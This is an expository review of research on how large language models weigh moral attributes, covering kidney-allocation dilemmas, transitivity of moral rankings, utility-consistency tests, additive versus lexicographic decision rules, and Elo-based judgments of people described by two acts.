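People cared about both age and drinking, and slightly more about age. The DeepSeek models chose almost entirely by age, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose almost entirely by drinking. Dickerson and colleagues describe these preferences as invariable, but judging by the win rates, the models went against them in 3% to 7% of cases. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had also chosen the 32-year-old who drank over the 90-year-old who didn't, so a large enough age gap could outweigh drinking.

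GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first by a smaller margin, and Gemma 3's two figures are too close to tell apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked all eight patients in the same order as people did. Every model agreed with people about the top two patients and the bottom two. The disagreements were all in the middle of the ranking, where a young heavy drinker is compared with an old light drinker.

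The order in the middle can matter in practice. Freedman and colleagues used the human weights in a simulated kidney exchange, but only to break ties between plans that saved equally many patients. The exchange matched patients of the top-ranked type nearly twice as often as those of the bottom-ranked type. This difference came from the order of the types, and changing the size of the weights without changing the order had hardly any effect.

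### Clear cases and close calls

For the third experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used pairs of patients from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which included some pairs designed to make nearly everyone agree and others designed to divide people. One set describes patients by years of life gained, child dependents, drinking and past serious crimes. The other uses years gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, and weight. Each model answered each pair 30 times, with no memory of its other answers.

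The models agreed closely with people in clear cases, but most went against the human majority in several contested ones. They gave more weight than people did to years gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity. In the models' choices, having child dependents or drinking less often did not make up for a criminal record.

In one of the clear cases, the favoured patient would gain 20 years instead of 5, has two dependents instead of none, has waited longer and has a healthier weight, but would work 30 hours a week instead of 40. This case is a trade-off, although Dickerson and colleagues describe the favoured patient in the clear cases as better on every attribute. Even so, 99% of human answers favoured that patient. People can therefore agree when attributes conflict, and apparently models can agree with them too. Modest differences in weights can easily reverse a close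 choice but not one as lopsided as this.

Individual people are also less consistent when the choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues repeated the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which analyzed 52 people, participants gave their less common answer at most 1% of the time in the clear cases and 12% to 14% of the time in the contested ones. The number of differing attributes doesn't explain this, since the lopsided pair above and the three contested pairs all differ on all five attributes. Using estimates of each person's weights, Boerstler and colleagues found that answers to the contested pairs changed more often when the two patients' totals were close.

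They also point out that some of the majorities are narrow. In one contested pair, 52.9% of answers favoured one patient and 47.1% the other, so a model that sides with the minority there departs little from human judgment.

### How much do the answers vary?

Dickerson and colleagues also fault the models for being too uniform. Across the 14 pairs in the first experiment, people chose against the majority 17.31% of the time. The eight models with published figures departed from their usual answers less often, from 0.24% of the time for Llama 3.3 to 6.31% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

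The comparison is between many people and one model, so most of the human variation may come from disagreement between people. When Boerstler and colleagues asked people the same questions repeatedly, people departed from their own usual answers about 4% of the time in one study and 7% in the other. The questions were different and the sessions were days apart, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but by this standard the models look about as consistent as a steady individual.

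Dickerson and colleagues reply that one deployed system may answer the same question for many users, so they ask whether its answers, taken together, resemble the range of human judgments. They say they don't mean to treat a model as a population. Their concern about giving one adviser so much influence is fair, but it has little bearing on whether the adviser weighs attributes well, since a thoughtful doctor would also give the same answer most of the time.

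Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a third option, flipping a coin, to see whether models would decline to choose if allowed. In the original survey, a separate group of 62 people had used that option in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30%. Most models hardly ever used it, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so much less often than people. Replacing the coin with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

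However, people may choose a coin flip for reasons other than indifference. When McElfresh and colleagues forced people to choose between two patients, 83% of answers went to the more popular patient. With the coin available, 62% went to that patient, 8% to the other and 30% to the coin. If those who flipped had been indifferent, they should have split evenly when forced, giving the popular patient only 77%. Many of them probably had a preference but didn't want to act on it. In one example, one patient has three drinks a week and the other has four. People overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker when forced to choose, but most preferred to flip a coin when they could.

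They also tested whether people hesitate whenever neither patient is better in every respect. This rule didn't best describe any of the 106 people in their second study who ever flipped a coin. The models may therefore be decisive because they are more willing than people to let a small advantage decide who gets the kidney. Their decisiveness doesn't show that they overlook conflicts between attributes.

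### Training models on human choices

If models disagree with people about weights, examples of human choices might correct them. McElfresh and colleagues had also given 132 people 40 random pairs each. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on each person's first 30 choices, 3,960 in all, and had the models predict the remaining ten. They used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs little computation because it trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged.

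Qwen-3-14B improved the most with fine-tuning, from 58.03% correct to 76.67%, and the other three models reached between 69% and 74%. A decision tree trained on the same choices, using at most four questions about the patients, scored 77.56%. The fine-tuned models had learned roughly as much about people's shared priorities as a very simple rule can capture.

Before training, all four models scored between 54% and 58%, when guessing would give 50%. These scores are puzzling because one of the models, Gemma 3 27B, had favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers about 85% of the time in the second experiment. It should have done better even if it weighed the attributes somewhat differently. The random pairs are harder because the differences are smaller, but part of the improvement may have come from learning to handle the task rather than from any change in priorities.

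After training on answers that included coin flips, the models began to flip coins too, but usually in different cases from the person. More than 60% of their flips came where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had.

The training prompts also did not identify whose choices they were, so the models could learn only what people had in common. In a separate test of personalisation, Dickerson and colleagues showed eight of the nine original models 20 choices by one person and asked them to predict that person's other 20. With forced choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose the most, from 58.47% to 64.24%, while GPT-4o's fell from 60.51% to 57.19%. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82.44%, so the examples contained enough information to predict an individual's choices, but the language models made little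 use of it.

### Is the human majority the right standard?

All of these comparisons use human choices as the benchmark, but a majority can be wrong. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, also question the assumption that a machine should do what a person would do in its place, because people don't always judge humans and AI systems by the same standard. The benchmark can also change over time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found that simple models of people's moral preferences predicted their choices less well as time passed, so it is unclear which version of a person's preferences an AI system should follow.

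A model can differ from people in ways that look like an improvement. *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a test in which a GPT-5 chat model chose between patients with the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The model had only a 30.5% chance of choosing a patient with a high-status occupation over an hourly or service worker, whereas in human health systems higher status often brings faster access. But it had an 80.7% chance of choosing an Indigenous patient over a White one, so it was not impartial. Each comparison tested a single attribute, and the results show that whether a model agrees with people in such tests depends on which attributes the researcher picks.

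Dickerson and colleagues accept much of this. They call their study diagnostic, decline to say which ethical theory is right, and argue that agreement with the majority can't be the only test of a model. They want systems to reflect the range of reasonable judgments and to show uncertainty where people are uncertain. They also acknowledge that their human data come mainly from Western, educated and fairly wealthy populations.

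They give a similar answer to the objection that the cases are artificial. Real allocation involves medical compatibility, logistics and regulation, so they limit their conclusions to value judgments in simplified choices. Freedman and colleagues were equally cautious about the weights they estimated from people's answers, and advised against using them in a real exchange without input from medical experts, patients and other stakeholders. These limits don't undermine the comparison of priorities, but a model's distance from the survey answers does not measure how badly it would allocate kidneys.

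### Different weights or unstable answers?

Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models' disagreements with people in contested cases reflect stable differences in how they resolve conflicts rather than noise. If so, this differs from the car dilemmas, where some models changed their choices when only the labels changed. Consistent choices across repeated runs aren't enough to establish this conclusion, because a model that always chose Patient A, regardless of the patients' attributes, would also be consistent.

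The paper's own checks repeated the first experiment with the patients swapped, with the questions in a different order, and with no memory of earlier answers. Choices that involved only age and drinking almost never changed; the one exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which changed two when the questions were reordered. Choices that involved dependents were less stable. Swapping the patients changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's usual answer in about five of the 14 pairs, so its apparent preference for fewer dependents may not be real.

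In the second experiment, removing the memory of earlier answers changed some models' priorities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku now put age before drinking. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed label bias rather than different weights. They chose Patient A whenever age and drinking conflicted, with a young heavy drinker against an old light drinker in the same state of health. The third experiment also asked each question without memory, and Dickerson and colleagues don't mention swapping the patients in it. A preference for Patient A may therefore explain some of the disagreement in the contested cases, but not the agreement in the clear ones, where the favoured patient was sometimes A and sometimes B.

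Another odd result involves temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At the default temperature, five models always chose a patient who had one drink a day over one who had two, but at both a lower and a higher temperature they always chose the heavier drinker. Raising and lowering the temperature should not both completely reverse the choice, so something else about those runs probably differed, such as the order of the patients.

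The best evidence for different weights comes from the main version of the second experiment, which swapped the patients' positions in half of the comparisons. A model that chose by position would have picked the lighter drinker or the younger patient about half the time. Llama 3.3 picked the lighter drinker 96% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 picked the younger patient 97% of the time, so label bias can't explain either result. At least when they answered the whole series in one conversation, both models had consistent priorities, which differed from the human balance in opposite directions.

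## Do a model's moral choices fit a stable ranking?

In the kidney comparisons, some models had stable priorities between two attributes, age and drinking. A wider test sets many moral considerations against one another to check whether all the choices are consistent.

### Circles and rankings

A judge might compare three minor wrongs: a staff member talks over a mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. The judge might think the interruption is worse than the insult, the insult is worse than the general's remark, and the general's remark is worse than the interruption. These judgments form a cycle, so they violate transitivity.

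If a judge rates A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no scores for wrongness could produce those judgments, because A would need a higher score than itself. The judge is therefore not applying the weighted additive rule or the lexicographic rule with fixed priorities, since both rank the options in order.

A consistent ranking is necessary for this kind of weighing, but it doesn't prove that the model is doing it. A model that always condemned whichever wrong took more words to describe would produce a perfect ranking (barring ties in length) without weighing any moral attribute.

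Whether moral choices must fit a stable ranking is open to dispute. According to Overcoming Bias' *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, the philosopher Larry Temkin argues that moral intuitions are commonly intransitive, so we must give up either transitivity or some strong intuitions.

### Seven principles in pairs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for circles: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, including the three above. Each wrong violates one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. They showed each model two wrongs at a time and asked it to give the number, 1 or 2, of the morally worse one. Each pair is a trade-off case because each wrong violates a principle that the other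 does not.

Seven principles make 21 pairs. Wasson and colleagues used human ratings to build all 21 at six levels of severity, and presented every pair in both orders. That gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets across the five models.

The researchers read the probability that the model gave to "1" and to "2" as the first token, or unit of text, of its answer, rather than asking each question many times. This gives an exact figure for each choice, with no sampling noise. The method ruled out Claude, which does not provide these probabilities. It also required switching off reasoning in all five models, because the probabilities can't be extracted after a model has reasoned.

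Wasson and colleagues then applied three tests to each set:

- The loose test (the "weak utility model") asks whether there is a ranking that the model follows at least half the time in every pair.
- The decisive test (the "high certainty model") raises the bar to 90% in every pair.
- The mixture test (the "general random utility model") allows the model to have several rankings and draw one at random for each choice.

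The mixture test allows a model's judgments to vary, but only within limits. Suppose a model judges A worse than B 90% of the time, and B worse than C 90% of the time. At most 10% of the rankings it draws can contradict the first judgment and at most 10% the second, so at least 80% must agree with both. To pass, the model must therefore judge A worse than C at least 80% of the time.

Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the loose test, 8 the decisive test and 13 the mixture test. The table breaks these results down by model. Its last column shows how many of the 21 verdicts changed when the presentation order was reversed. It is based on the rankings that Wasson and colleagues list, and covers only cases where both orders gave a ranking.

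| Model | Loose (of 12) | Decisive (of 12) | Mixture (of 12) | Verdicts changed by reversing the order (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 18 to 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 17 to 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 20 |

Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 fit a ranking, which is far more than chance would produce, although Wasson and colleagues stress how weak and unstable the rankings are. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices fit a ranking, so if each choice were made by coin toss, we would expect none of the 60 sets to fit one.

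Most of the failures were also near misses. A set contains 35 groups of three principles, and random choices would produce a circle in about nine of them. Of the 24 sets that failed the loose test, 15 had only one circle, and the worst had five. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each failed at the second severity level because of the same single circle, among the mayor, the bulldog and the general. Both models produced it in both presentation orders, so the inconsistency was stable.

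The mixture test is harder to interpret. A model that chose A over B and B over C 99% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time, would pass the decisive test but fail the mixture test, which requires at least 98% for the last pair. Llama 4's one decisive set failed the mixture test, so failing it doesn't necessarily mean that a model's choices are disorderly. Passing it doesn't show that a model has moral priorities either, because a completely indifferent model, with a probability of one half in every pair, would pass both the loose test and the mixture test.

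### Reversing the order

For each model and severity level, Wasson and colleagues compared the results from the two presentation orders. In 26 of the 30 comparisons, either the ranking changed or the circles that prevented a ranking did.

That count treats a single swapped pair in the same way as a complete reversal, and the last column of the table shows how far apart the models were. GPT-5.2's rankings barely moved, and neither did DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek never held a ranking decisively. In the other three models, reversing the order changed at least 17 of the 21 verdicts. These models mostly picked the same number both times, which is label bias. (The comparison covers five severity levels for GPT-5.2 and four for DeepSeek, but only two each for Grok and Gemini and one for Llama 4.)

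At the most severe level, for example, Grok ranked the liberty violation worst and the loyalty violation least bad. When the order was reversed, it ranked loyalty worst and liberty least bad. This second ranking passed the decisive test.

If the pairs always listed the principles in the same order, label bias alone could produce a ranking that matches that order. Even a clear ranking is therefore poor evidence of a model's priorities if it comes from only one presentation order.

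Changes in ranking between severity levels are less worrying, because each level uses different wrongs. At the third level, the sanctity violation was sex with a dead loved one, and GPT-5.2 ranked it worst. At the mildest level, it was a gay man in a bar offering sex for a drink, and the model ranked it least bad or second least bad. A sensible judge might well do the same, so a model can weigh particular acts consistently without a fixed ranking of principles.

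### Averages that look orderly

Researchers often average a model's answers before analysing them. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets of answers, four of the five models passed both the loose test and the mixture test, even though none of Gemini's 12 sets had passed the mixture test separately. The four models' rankings were nearly identical, with physical care first and loyalty last, as with most people.

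Wasson and colleagues call this an *aggregation artifact*. An invented example with three wrongs shows how it can arise:

| | A judged worse than B | B judged worse than C | A judged worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Second set | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

The first set is a circle, since the model usually judges C worse than A. The second is a circle in the opposite direction. Their average, however, ranks A above B and B above C, and it passes the mixture test. With three options, any probabilities between one third and two thirds pass that test, so averaging tends to hide opposite errors that cancel out. Averaging cannot create a failure, because the average must pass the test if every separate set does.

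Still, Wasson and colleagues go too far in calling the average rankings an illusion. They write that the averages matched none of the separate sets, but in their detailed results GPT-5.2 produced its average ranking at the fourth severity level, in both presentation orders. They also averaged over both presentation order and severity level. Averaging over the two orders is ordinary counterbalancing and may reveal a weak but real preference, whereas averaging over severity levels merges answers to different questions. Averaging only the two orders within each level would show which step creates the orderly result, but they report only the average of all 12 sets.

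The agreement with people about care and loyalty may also have a simpler explanation. At every level, human raters had judged the physical-care violation more severe than the loyalty violation. At the mildest level, the care violation is a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler, and the loyalty violation is a mayor saying that the neighbouring town is much better. A model could rank the teacher's act as worse because it is more severe, without giving more weight to physical care in general.

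### A test from economics

Fitting a ranking of seven wrongs is a modest requirement. Economists use a more demanding test, in which they check whether a long series of choices could come from maximising one *utility function*, a formula that scores every possible option.

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) applied it to 39 models in October 2024. He asked how far they agreed, from 0 to 5, with five statements: that it is morally acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, to let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient, to use personal data without consent for social benefit, to risk harm to a few to save many, and to restrict autonomy for the general welfare.

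In the first of 161 rounds, the models could answer freely. In each of the others, they had to pick from a list of 100 combinations of answers that all used the same total number of units. Moving one point along the scale used two units for one statement and one unit for each of the others, so a model could move further on one statement only by moving less on another. The number of units per point for each statement changed between rounds, and so did the end of each scale from which the units were counted.

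If a model picks combination X in one round when Y would have used less of its budget, and picks Y in another round when X would have used less, no utility function of the kind the test assumes can explain both choices. The test also looks for longer chains of choices that contradict one another in this way. Seror scored each model from 0 to 1, where 1 means no contradictions, and compared its score with those of 1,000 simulated series of random picks from the same lists.

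Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of the random series. About two would do so by chance, so at least some of the models probably weren't choosing at random. But passing this test meant only that a model was more consistent than random picking. The seven scored between 0.33 and 0.42. A score of 0.40 means the contradictions disappear only if each choice is taken to show a preference over just those options that cost at most 40% of the budget.

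Seror points out that these scores may understate a model's consistency, because the combination it ranks highest may not have been among the 100 listed. Even so, 32 of the 39 models failed, and some always chose "Option 1". Size did not seem to help. A Llama model with one billion parameters passed, while one with 405 billion scored no better than 88% of the random series.

He also estimated the ideal answers of the seven models that passed. These answers were close to the middle of each scale, and the five statements had roughly equal weight. He sees signs of a shared moral core, but choosing at random would tend to give similar estimates, because the design treats the two ends of each scale in much the same way.

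The score itself also has a problem. It comes from studies of shopping, where more is always better, and it works by shrinking every budget towards a fixed starting point. But in a survey, the ideal answer may lie in the middle of the scale. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (Seror, 2024, revised July 2026), a paper on the survey method, therefore uses a different measure, the largest share of rounds that fit a single ideal answer.

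### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Seror reports that some models have "approximately stable moral preferences", whereas Wasson and colleagues emphasise instability. Much of the difference comes from their standards, since Seror tests whether a model beats random choice, and Wasson and colleagues test whether a set satisfies an exact condition. Applying each standard to the other study reverses the impression, because the 36 sets that fit a ranking are far more than chance would produce, and none of Seror's models came close to a perfect score.

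The tasks also differ in difficulty, since comparing two sentences is much easier than choosing among 100 rows of five numbers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and averaged more than 0.997 on the same kind of score, higher than people in comparable experiments. In Seror's study, three versions of GPT-3.5 scored between 0.27 and 0.29, no better than chance. The choices differed in subject as well as format, but a gap this large suggests that a low score may reflect the task's complexity more than a lack of priorities.

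Reasoning might change the results of both studies. Seror told the models to answer without explanation, and Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off. Andrews cites other research in which models that used additional reasoning violated the axioms of rational choice substantially less often. Wasson and colleagues leave open whether the same would happen with moral rankings.

### Are people more consistent?

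The three ranking tests come from research on people. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) found that the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with both the loose test and the mixture test. The version that allowed little error fit their choices poorly.

People therefore seem far more orderly than the models, but the comparison is uneven. Researchers can't read a person's choice probabilities directly. They have to estimate them from repeated choices, so their tests must allow for sampling error. Wasson and colleagues also cite this study as an example of pooling answers across items, so its closest counterpart among the models is the averaged data. Most of the models look much like people on that data, where four of the five passed the loose and mixture tests and all five failed the decisive one.

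A test like Seror's provides stronger evidence of human consistency. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war when bombing civilians would save a larger number of soldiers. The 21 scenarios varied in how many soldiers were at risk and how many each civilian death would save. Most scenarios offered compromises as well as the two extremes. Each person went through the scenarios twice, and what changed between rounds was either whether the civilians had supported the war or whether the soldiers had volunteered.

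Depending on the version, between 71% and 78% of people never contradicted themselves, whereas simulated random responders typically contradicted themselves 61 times. Someone who always spares every civilian can't be inconsistent, so the people who sometimes compromised are a better test. About 60% of them never contradicted themselves. They could not have done this by following one absolute rule, and Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people weigh the lives of civilians against those of soldiers.

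This result is much better than that of Seror's models, but the task was also much easier, with two quantities to balance and at most seven options. Seror's human study is closer in method, though still simpler. In that study, 469 French respondents answered two policy questions under 19 different constraints, and on average 82% of a person's answers fitted a single ideal point. That figure uses his newer measure, so we can't compare it with the models' scores.

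People's moral rankings can also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 participants in total. When people rated cases separately, they thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When they saw the two cases together, they reversed that judgment. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether such effects are larger in models than in people.

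## By what rule do models combine moral considerations?

A model whose choices fit a ranking could be following the weighted additive rule or the lexicographic rule, among others. Choices alone often can't show which rule it follows, and some designs described so far could not have distinguished these two even with unlimited data.

### When two rules give the same answers

Suppose patients differ in age, drinking and general health, and each attribute has one better and one worse value. An additive judge gives 4 points for youth, 2 for light drinking and 1 for good health. A lexicographic judge looks at age first, then drinking, then health. As in the second kidney experiment, there are 28 pairs of patients. Both judges choose the better patient in the 19 dominance cases. The other nine pairs are trade-offs of six kinds.

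| First patient is better on | First patient is worse on | Additive total for the first patient | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Drinking | 4 − 2 = +2 | 2 |
| Age | Health | 4 − 1 = +3 | 2 |
| Drinking | Health | 2 − 1 = +1 | 2 |
| Age | Drinking and health | 4 − 2 − 1 = +1 | 1 |
| Age and health | Drinking | 4 + 1 − 2 = +3 | 1 |
| Age and drinking | Health | 4 + 2 − 1 = +5 | 1 |

In every row, the first patient leads on the most important attribute that differs, so the lexicographic judge chooses that patient. The additive judge does too, because every total is positive. The two judges agree on all 28 pairs because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1, so the less important attributes can never outweigh a more important one. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) relies on the same equivalence when it uses powers of two as weights to represent "take the best",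 a well-known lexicographic rule.

Even a judge who lets the lesser attributes together outweigh the main one is hard to detect in such a design. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, only one of the 28 choices changes. A young heavy drinker in poor health now loses to an old light drinker in good health, because 4 − 3 − 2 = −1. So where Dickerson and colleagues report that a single attribute dominated a model's choices in the kidney experiment, an additive rule with one large weight would explain the data equally well.

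Graded attributes make the rules easier to tell apart. If each attribute has three levels, a patient can be one step ahead on age and two steps behind on both drinking and health. With the original weights, the additive total is 4 − (2 × 2) − (2 × 1) = −2, so the additive judge chooses the other patient, while the lexicographic judge still goes by age. An additive judge can still imitate the lexicographic one, but it needs steeper weights, such as 9, 3 and 1. The weights must become steeper as the number of levels grows. With ten levels, one step on the top attribute would have to be worth more than nine steps on the next.

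The review *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* lists the *lexicographic semiorder*, which works like the lexicographic rule but treats negligible differences as ties. A judge who puts age first but ignores a gap of one year would give the kidney to a 19-year-old with two dependents over an 18-year-old with none, as an additive judge might. To tell the two judges apart, an experimenter can hold the age gap fixed and vary the number of dependents. The additive judge should switch at some point, whereas the semiorder judge should make the same choice as long as the difference in dependents isn't negligible.

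### Graded trade-offs between four attributes

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested models on choices between two options whose attributes were each rated low, medium or high. Every choice was a trade-off, with each option better than the other on at least one attribute. The three sets of problems concerned drugs, public policies and software rather than moral dilemmas. In the drug set, the model had to choose the drug that would most improve patients' outcomes over five years, given each drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

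They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. For each combination of model, setting and subject, they fitted a formula to the choices on 400 problems and used it to predict the choices on another 100. If *p* is the probability of choosing option A, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each *d* is A's lead on one attribute, from −2 to 2, and each β is that attribute's weight. This is the weighted additive rule with some randomness, since a larger total makes the choice of A more likely but not certain. The constant β₀ captures any general leaning towards the label A.

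The formula predicted 80.4% of the new choices. A rule that gave every attribute the same weight predicted 69.2%, and one that counted how many attributes each option led on predicted 63.4%. The models therefore gave some attributes more weight than others, and the formula captured much of that weighting.

The rule's success looks even better given how inconsistent the models were. Each model answered four versions of each problem, three times each, with the order of the attributes varied and the labels swapped between versions. Two answers to the same problem agreed only 73.3% of the time, so the more common answer made up, on average, at most about 86% of the answers. No rule based only on the attributes could have predicted more than that.

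Freedman and Toni didn't test whether the models followed a lexicographic rule, which ranks attributes in a fixed order and uses a lower one only to break ties, but they published the relative weights for two of their settings. When Qwen3-14B chose between policies without extended reasoning, effectiveness had 40% of the total weight, compliance 22%, safety 22% and ease of implementation 16%. Two steps on compliance would therefore outweigh one step on effectiveness. With three levels per attribute, effectiveness would need more than two thirds of the total weight to imitate a lexicographic rule. Ministral-3-14B's weights for software were similarly spread out, with 38% for reliability. These weights are evidence against a fixed order of priority, though a model that changed its top attribute from one answer to the next could produce similar weights on average.

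They also tried a more flexible formula, a lookup table that could assign any probability to any combination of differences and so capture any kind of interaction. It predicted 80.6% of choices, hardly more than simple addition. This is weak evidence that interactions were absent, because the table had, on average, fewer than two training problems for each of the 232 possible combinations of differences in a trade-off (counting mirror images as one). It used an additive estimate to make up for much of the missing data.

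The additive formula predicted two models' choices about as well with six attributes as with four. In Freedman and Toni's six-attribute test, the models chose between plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, and the formula predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's. If the added attributes had overloaded the models, their choices should have become less orderly.

A study of loyalty suggests that how models weigh moral considerations may depend on the question they are asked. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on cases in which someone witnesses a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a family member. The crimes had four levels of severity. The models answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would. Reporting became more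 common in their answers as the crime grew more serious and less common as the relationship grew closer. But closeness had little effect on judgments of what is right and much more on predictions of what people do. The models' own decisions resembled their judgments of what is right.

A model may therefore have no single weight for loyalty that an experimenter could measure once and apply everywhere. The small effect of closeness on judgments of what is right is also hard to interpret. The models favoured reporting in over 90% of the typical cases, which left little room for any other consideration to have a visible effect.

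### The attribute a model names

Freedman and Toni also tried the simpler method of asking the models to name the most important attribute along with each answer. The named attribute was the one that contributed most to the predicted choice, according to the fitted formula, 61.0% of the time. Naming one of the four attributes at random would match 25% of the time. When the same model was asked in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was, its answers matched the formula about as often (61.3%).

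When one of the drug attributes was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't naming attributes arbitrarily. Some of the mismatches reflect close calls between two attributes. In a version of the comparison based on the option the model chose, the stated and inferred attributes differed in 42% of cases where the top two contributions were closest and 11% of cases where they were furthest apart.

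Freedman and Toni examined 314 cases in which the attribute a model stated in its explanation differed from the one inferred from its pattern of choices. They removed one of the two attributes from the description and checked whether the choice changed. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated one changed it in 36.0%. A model's explanation is therefore some evidence about its rule, but its pattern of choices is better evidence.

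### Judging a person by two acts

In the largest test of how models combine moral considerations, the models judge character. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a benchmark called the Moral Composition Arena. The researchers began with 229 acts, most of them from published studies in moral psychology. A model saw two people, each described by one act, and had to say which was morally better.

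From these choices they gave each act an Elo rating, the kind that chess players have. Every act starts at 1,000 points. After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. An act rated *g* points above another should win with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400))

They then chose 20 of the acts, covering four strengths (extreme wrong, minor wrong, minor virtue and extreme virtue) for each of five moral values: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They combined every two acts from different values into a profile of a person who had done both, which gave 160 profiles. The models compared pairs of profiles in the same way, and each profile received its own rating. Altogether the models made 29,134 choices.

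The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in the profiles' ratings. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is not strong evidence for addition, because almost any rule in which both acts count would produce a high figure. Only differences in rating between profiles with equal sums reveal the rule.

One group of profiles combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, such as pulling a stranger and a baby from a burning car and lying to a friend to avoid giving them a lift from the airport. Another group combined two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and giving a homeless person a spare sandwich. The two groups had almost the same average sum, 2,119 and 2,120 points, so a judge who added the ratings should have rated them about equally. But the profiles with an extreme virtue were rated 35 points higher on average, and they came out ahead in all ten models. The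 effect is modest, since a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of the time by the Elo formula.

Label bias can't explain the gap, because Zhang and colleagues randomised which profile came first, and the models chose the first one between 48% and 55% of the time. A more serious worry is that some acts may have been misclassified, since volunteering to treat highly contagious patients in a deadly epidemic counted as a minor virtue. But there was still a gap of 37 points when they regrouped the profiles by the judgments of three human annotators.

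### Is the model adding after all?

The profile ratings were also more bunched together than the sums. An extra 100 points in the sum went with only about 86 extra points in the profile's rating. The rating procedure could have caused this by itself, so Zhang and colleagues ran it on choices made by a simulated judge. The judge took each model's act ratings as the true values, scored each profile as the exact sum of its acts' ratings, and always chose the profile with the higher total.

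If the procedure caused no distortion, an extra 100 points in the sum would have come with an increase of 100 in the profile's rating, but the increase was 97. Correcting for this difference raises the models' figure only from 86 to 89, so the procedure explains little of the bunching. However, the simulated judge is perfectly consistent. Models that were less consistent about two acts than about one could also produce bunched ratings, whatever rule they used.

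The simulation also does not show that the 35-point gap departs from addition, because it assumes that the act ratings are the right values to add. A rating depends on how often an act wins, which may not accurately reflect how much better the act is. Once an act beats nearly all the others, making it more heroic can hardly raise its rating.

Suppose a model's true values are 10 for an extreme virtue, 2 for a minor virtue, −2 for a minor wrong and −10 for an extreme wrong. If the model simply adds these values, an extreme virtue with a minor wrong scores 8, which is higher than the 4 for two minor virtues. An extreme wrong with a minor virtue scores −8, which is lower than the −4 for two minor wrongs. Zhang and colleagues found both of these orders. A model that adds would therefore show their result if the ratings placed extreme acts closer to the middle than their true values.

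In one check, they dropped the profiles containing acts that had won or lost every comparison, whose ratings were most likely to be squeezed. The gap grew to 43 points, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation. In another, they let the profile's rating depend on the sum along a curve instead of a straight line, which left the gap at 35 points. But neither check stretches the values of the individual acts before adding them. The results establish that we can't predict a model's view of a person just by adding up ratings of single acts, but it is less certain that the model itself departs from addition.

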